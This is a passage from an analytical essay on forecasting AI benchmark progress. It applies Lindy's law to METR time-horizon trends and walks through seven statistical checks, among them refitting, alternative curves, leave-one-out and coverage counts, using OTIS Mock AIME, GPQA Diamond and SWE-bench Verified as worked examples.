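Alexander's case for expecting the trend to continue rests on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process nobody understands will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Under this rule, a trend that has run for T years has an s/(T + s) chance of ending within the next s years. Counting from 2019, T is 7, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. Alexander argues that anyone who predicts an earlier plateau needs either a model of how AI progress works or a reason to reject this default.

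The answer depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend. Alexander counts from the last change in the trend, but METR's doubling times suggest that the rate changed in 2024. Counting from the first reasoning model in September 2024, the trend was 20 months old in May 2026, and the same rule gives a 55% chance that it ends within two years. It could end in a speed-up or a slowdown. Lindy's law is a fair reply to someone who assumes that growth must soon level off, but it gives little support for any particular growth rate in 2028.

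### After the suite filled up

Ge and colleagues' model of base and reasoning capabilities has not been properly tested. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flatten only after that. METR added the last model on its plot, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May 2026, about two months before the two forecasts separate. It added the warning about horizons above 16 hours at the same time.

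Measurements near the top of the suite also depend more on the analyst's choices. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical method that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. An error of this kind changes the shape of the curve at its recent end, where the competing forecasts differ. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR follows were "getting harder to measure".

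Later evidence about the pace has to come from other sources, which conflict. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is hard to reconcile with a plateau from mid-2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that growth on real work is much slower than the extrapolations imply. For September 2026, a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while the companies' own data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The 26.7 hours is itself an extrapolation, and everyday research is messier than METR's self-contained tasks, so a large gap in level is expected. Naam's evidence on growth is more relevant. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR extrapolation or *AI 2027* predicted. But that series covers only a few months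 and uses different tasks from METR's, and several curves would fit it too.

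## Checks that expose a forecast built on too little data

The August 2024 forecast for OTIS Mock AIME was 53 points too low within a year, even though the five scores it used lay close to a line. The forecaster could not reasonably have foreseen o1-mini, which OpenAI released the next month, but an afternoon's work in a spreadsheet would have shown how little anyone could conclude from five scores. The seven checks below use those same scores where possible. Only some of them would have revealed the problem.

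### 1. Refit at successive origins

The forecaster fits the curve to the first three scores, then to the first four, and so on. Each time, they plot the estimated midpoint, ceiling and threshold date against the date of the latest score. If an estimate moves the same way with each new score, the next score will probably move it that way too. A midpoint that always falls just after the latest score is especially suspicious, because early fits tend to put it there whatever the true curve is.

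On GPQA Diamond, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the estimated midpoint is April 2024 with three scores, July with four, September with five, six or seven, and August with eight. A forecaster who waited for two consecutive refits to agree would have started trusting the line in June 2024. That would have worked well, since the frontier score in September was 62%, almost exactly halfway between the floor and the ceiling.

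The same rule fails badly on OTIS Mock AIME. Refits with three, four and five scores put the midpoint in early December, mid-November and late November 2025. The dates agree to within about three weeks, but all are about a year late. Some agreement is automatic because successive fits share most of their data, and steady estimates show only that growth has been steady so far.

### 2. Map the curves that fit almost as well

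Fitting software reports the best curve, but many others may fit nearly as well. To find them, the forecaster fixes the ceiling at one value after another, finds the best growth rate and midpoint for each, and records how closely the curve fits. The table shows the results for the five OTIS Mock AIME scores, using a line fitted to the logits of p/C as before.

| Assumed ceiling | Typical miss on the five scores | Estimated midpoint | Forecast for August 2025 |
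|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.54 points | November 2025 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.54 points | May 2025 | 30% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | August 2024 | 18% |
| 15% | 0.70 points | April 2024 | 14% |

The scores are rounded to whole percentages, so differences of a few hundredths of a point mean nothing. These five scores can't show whether the frontier was a tenth of the way up or well past the midpoint.

There is a standard cutoff for "almost as well". A ceiling C stays in the 95% range if

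(S(C) − S_min)/s² < 3.84

where S(C) is the sum of the squared misses with that ceiling, S_min is the lowest such sum, and s is the size of the noise. Here the scatter of the scores suggests a noise of about 0.85 points. The 15% ceiling then gives about 1.4, so it stays in. The cutoff assumes plenty of data, and with five scores it should really be higher still.

Sandberg and colleagues plotted the fitting error for every combination of ceiling and midpoint as data arrived from a slightly noisy sigmoid. At first, combinations across a large area of the plot fitted about equally well. The area later narrowed to a long trench, and one clear minimum appeared only after more data. They compare the trench to Rosenbrock's banana function, a curved valley used to test optimisation software because its lowest point is hard to find. A long trench in such a plot means that there are too few data to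 determine the ceiling and midpoint. It also makes the usual error bars from fitting software unreliable, because they assume that the error rises evenly on all sides of the best fit.

Even this map can give false confidence, because it covers only one family of curves. The forecasts in the table run from 14% to 38%, but the frontier score in August 2025 was 91%.

### 3. Compare estimates before and after the data

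If a Bayesian fit gives nearly the same range for a parameter after the scores as before them, the forecast came from the assumptions.

In the imaginary 200-question benchmark, the true growth rate is 0.15 a month. If the forecaster starts from a borrowed rate of 0.15 ± 0.03, adding three scores from months 0, 4 and 8 reduces the uncertainty only to 0.027, so those scores contribute almost nothing. Using six scores up to month 20 instead reduces it to 0.016, a cut of nearly half.

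A second version of this check is to change the starting assumption and see how much the forecast changes. If the forecaster starts from 0.10 ± 0.03 instead, the predicted date for reaching 90% moves from month 39 to month 52 with three scores, but only to month 42 with six.

Ordinary curve fits contain the same kind of assumption, but it is harder to see. If a forecaster fixes the ceiling at 100%, no score can change it. Fitting programs also let users set limits on each parameter. If the estimated ceiling lies exactly on its limit, the user's choice of limit determined the estimate.

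A large change is reassuring, but it proves only that the scores had some influence. The OTIS Mock AIME scores determined the growth rate up to July 2024 quite well, but the rate changed two months later.

### 4. Swap the curve and the ceiling

An S-curve doesn't have to be logistic. Another candidate is the cumulative normal distribution, written Φ, and there is a decent argument for it. Suppose a model solves every task shorter than its time horizon, and the horizon grows exponentially from h₀ at a rate g. If the logarithms of the task lengths follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the score at time t is

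p(t) = Φ((ln h₀ + gt − μ)/s)

Task lengths on SWE-bench Verified are roughly log-normal. Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* reports that annotators expected 39% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. A log-normal distribution with those shares has a median of 19 minutes and predicts that about one task in 500 would take longer than four hours, while the annotators counted three. However, METR found the annotators' estimates too optimistic, and real models also fail some short tasks.

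The next table shows four curves fitted to the five OTIS Mock AIME scores and to the first seven GPQA Diamond scores, the last of which is from September 2024. The ceiling is 100% throughout.

| Curve | Typical miss on the five OTIS scores | OTIS Mock AIME reaches 50% | GPQA Diamond reaches 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.54 points | November 2025 | July 2025 |
| Normal distribution | 0.54 points | May 2026 | August 2025 |
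| Gompertz | 0.59 points | March 2027 | January 2026 |
| Straight line | 0.86 points | June 2031 | November 2025 |
| Actual frontier | | late 2024 | July 2025 |

On GPQA Diamond the four dates lie within about six months of each other. On OTIS Mock AIME they are spread over five and a half years, and a ceiling of 50% or less gives no date. A forecaster who published only the logistic date would have hidden nearly all of that uncertainty. Even this spread understated the problem, because every curve in the table assumed no sudden change and the true date came before all four forecasts.

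The table also shows why a good in-sample fit (a close match to the scores used in fitting) can't be used to check a forecast. The typical misses of the logistic and Gompertz curves differ by only 0.05 points, but the dates they predict are more than a year apart. The fit is measured only where the curves nearly coincide, while the forecast depends on where they separate. Extra parameters make this worse, since a more flexible curve always fits the old scores at least as well.

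In *Technological forecasting* (1998), Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam tested whether a good fit identifies the right model, using simulated data whose source they knew. Sandberg and colleagues quote them as saying that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification".

Testing a curve on individual results left out of the fit is better, but it may not separate trends that diverge only later. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares its four trends using ELPD-LOO, an estimate of how well each one predicts a result left out of the fit. The trends differ by at most about 6 points on this measure and are almost equally well calibrated, yet they imply very different futures. The test barely separates them because the left-out results come from the same years as the rest, when the trends agree.

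The choice of curve can also change the data behind a forecast. Each time horizon comes from a curve fitted to one model's results, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Someone extending a trend in horizons should therefore rerun the forecast with those alternatives.

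### 5. Drop one model at a time

The forecaster removes one model, refits the line, then puts the model back and repeats with the next. If the forecast changes a lot when one model is removed, it is only as reliable as that model's score. The newest model deserves the most attention because a point at the end of a line has the most influence on its slope.

The OTIS Mock AIME forecast from December 2024 used seven scores, and its line reaches 90% in early October 2025. Leaving out any one of the five oldest models moves that date to between early August and late September. Without o1-mini the date is late November, and without o1, the newest model, it is March 2026.

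The forecast looks fragile under this check because dropping the newest score, from o1, delays the predicted date for passing 90% by five months. The best score actually passed 90% in August 2025, two months before the date predicted with o1 and seven months before the date predicted without it. A newest score that is out of line with earlier ones may be a fluke or the start of a faster trend, and dropping it can't distinguish between the two.

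METR's original report on time horizons had the same problem with a possible speed-up in 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the speed-up was "pretty speculative" because only six data points supported it, but the updated data confirmed it. A forecast that fails this check needs a wider interval, but it may well turn out right.

Dropping groups of tasks is also a useful check. METR reports that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of its suite, hardly changes most models' 50% horizons but cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. This is mainly because of that model's high scores on RE-Bench, which seem legitimate. The cut would reduce the headline estimate of 12 hours to about 7.

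Some analysts also use the same procedure, called leave-one-out cross-validation, to choose between trends. They predict each left-out point from the rest and prefer the trend with the smallest errors. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* applied this to merge rates from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A merge rate is the share of AI-written code changes that a project's maintainers would accept. A flat line had a squared error of 0.0100, a line with one step up had 0.0117 and a gently rising line had 0.0129. The blog concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

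The flat line's smaller error doesn't show that merge rates aren't rising. The flat line typically misses by about 10 points and the rising line by about 11, which is a small difference in a short series. A flat line also has an advantage when data are scarce, because estimating a slope adds noise to every prediction. On average, including a slope improves predictions only if the true slope is larger than the standard error of its estimate. With six models spread evenly over a year and noise of 10 points, that standard error is 12 points a year. Merge rates could therefore rise by 10 points a year, which would matter a great deal in practice, and the flat line would still tend to predict better.

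Leave-one-out also mostly tests how well a model fills gaps between known points. Testing a forecast requires hiding the latest scores all at once. According to the blog, nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### 6. Simulate scores from a known curve

A forecaster can use artificial data to test whether the method would work if its assumptions were true. The forecaster picks a curve, generates scores from it at the same dates and with the same number of questions as the real ones, and applies the method to them. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often the forecasts come close to the truth.

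For the 200-question benchmark, the standard errors worked out earlier are enough to estimate the result without a simulation. With scores from months 0, 4 and 8, only about a third of forecasters would predict the date of reaching 90% to within six months. With six scores up to month 20, about nine in ten would. If a method succeeds only a third of the time when scores follow the curve it assumes, there is little reason to trust it on a real benchmark, where the curve may be different.

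This check covers only the problems that the forecaster thinks to simulate. If every artificial benchmark has constant growth, the method is never tested on a change like the arrival of the first reasoning models. Suppose instead that the growth rate doubles just after month 8. The frontier then reaches 90% in month 23, but a typical forecast from the first three scores still puts it at month 39. Changing the number of questions would not help, and the stated ranges would miss far more often than they should.

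It makes sense to simulate several kinds of curve, including one with a low ceiling and one with a change of pace, as Ho and colleagues did when they tested whether their method could detect a sudden speed-up. The set should also include a curve with no change of pace, to show how often the method reports a change that never happened.

### 7. Count how often the intervals hold

To check coverage, the forecaster makes the same kind of forecast on many older benchmarks and counts how many outcomes fall inside the stated intervals. If too few do, the intervals are too narrow.

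With few benchmarks, however, luck plays a large part. Suppose the intervals really are 90% intervals, and the forecaster tests them on ten independent benchmarks. The chance of exactly k hits is

(10 choose k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ

which is 35% for ten hits, 39% for nine and 19% for eight. That leaves 7% for seven or fewer. A forecaster who rejects a method at seven hits would therefore reject about one perfectly honest method in fourteen.

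A check that requires at least eight hits out of ten is more likely to pass a bad method than to fail a good one. Intervals that contain the outcome only 70% of the time would still pass 38% of the time. Measuring coverage near 90% with a standard error of 3 percentage points takes about 100 independent benchmarks, which is more than anyone is likely to have.

Real benchmarks are not independent either, since they share models and training methods. If each pair of benchmarks has a correlation of ρ between hits, then n benchmarks carry about as much information about coverage as

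n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten benchmarks and ρ = 0.3, that is 2.7.

Krakauer measures the overlap between scores with a different formula, the participation ratio:

(Σλₖ)²/Σλₖ²

The λₖ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. The formula gives 5 for five unrelated benchmarks and 1 for five that always move together. With Krakauer's eigenvalues for MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, it gives 1.24. That figure overstates the problem for coverage, because much of the correlation comes from newer models being better at everything, which a forecast already accounts for. Coverage depends on the correlation between forecast errors, which nobody seems to have measured across many benchmarks.

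In an extreme case, a method's intervals might contain the actual scores on all ten benchmarks in ordinary years and miss all ten whenever a new kind of model arrives, which happens one year in ten. The intervals would be correct 90% of the time in the long run. A test in an ordinary year would find all ten correct, but that would be no more evidence than one correct interval, because all ten are always right or wrong together.

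### Four leaderboards that seemed to level off

In November 2025, a forum user fitted logistic and cumulative normal curves to the scores on four leaderboards, apparently including SWE-bench Verified. The user left the ceilings unconstrained, hoping to find out what share of the tasks was unsolvable. All the curves levelled off below 80%.

The user sensibly rejected the idea that more than 20% of the tasks were broken, and thought the low ceilings more likely reflected slowing progress. A reply pointed out that Epoch AI had estimated the error rate on SWE-bench Verified at 5–10%.

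Later scores on SWE-bench Verified went well above the fitted ceiling. The top score reached 80.9% by the end of 2025 and 93.9% in 2026, when one of the benchmark's creators declared it saturated in a Hacker News comment. These scores refute the fit on this leaderboard but don't settle whether it holds on the other three.

A third explanation is that fitted S-curves tend to underestimate the ceiling, a bias that Modis found and that noise in the data makes worse. Agreement across four leaderboards is weak evidence against this explanation, because the same bias would affect all four.

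Using two kinds of curve was a good idea, but the logistic and normal curves are both symmetric and have similar shapes. A Gompertz curve approaches its ceiling more slowly and would probably have given higher estimates. Checking which other ceilings fitted the scores almost as well would also have shown whether the data ruled out a ceiling of 90% or 95%.

Evidence from the tasks would have been more useful than any of these fits, though it was also uncertain. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches for 27 issues and found one issue (3.7%) where the automatic grader had rejected valid work. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, so the result is compatible with both Epoch AI's estimate and OpenAI's finding of serious flaws in 16% of the tasks.

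A more promising test assumes steady progress, fits the curve to the lower part of a benchmark's rise, and checks whether later scores fall below it. One benchmark would give only a weak signal, so the test would combine several. This is sound if the ceiling comes from an audit, but if it comes from the fit, a ceiling that is too low will look like a slowdown, as it did here.

### What to report when the checks fail

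The least drastic response is to give a wider interval and state its confidence level. Modis complains that forecasters who quote an error of ±10% rarely mention that it usually refers to a confidence level of 68%, so the result will fall outside that range about one time in three. With three early scores on the 200-question benchmark, the range ends at month 64 at roughly 68% confidence and at month 230 at roughly 95%. A reader who sees the second figure will understand how little the forecaster knows.

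If such a range is useless, a forecast for an earlier date may still be useful. From the same three scores, the one-standard-error forecast is 9% to 21% for month 12 and 46% to 98% for month 36. The month 12 range could help someone plan the next round of tests, so the forecaster can publish it, leave out the month 36 range, and update the forecast when the next score arrives.

Pooling is the best option when similar benchmarks exist, since a single score and a growth rate borrowed from those benchmarks gave a forecast of month 34 to 46. The report should state how much of the forecast comes from the other benchmarks, because readers may otherwise count the forecast as separate evidence.

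Giving no date is the right answer when curves that fit about equally well disagree by years, or when some of them never reach the threshold. Sandberg and colleagues call giving up on such forecasts the trivial remedy, but admit that it is impractical because people still have to make decisions. But a forecaster who gives no date can still give a conditional forecast and a warning.

For OTIS Mock AIME in August 2024, that would have meant predicting about 18% by December if growth stayed constant, declining to say when the frontier would reach 50%, and adding that a jump could make both statements irrelevant. More than a fifth of the score histories that Ott and colleagues classified had a late jump. This is a rough reason to give a jump much more than a token probability, but it doesn't help predict when one will come.
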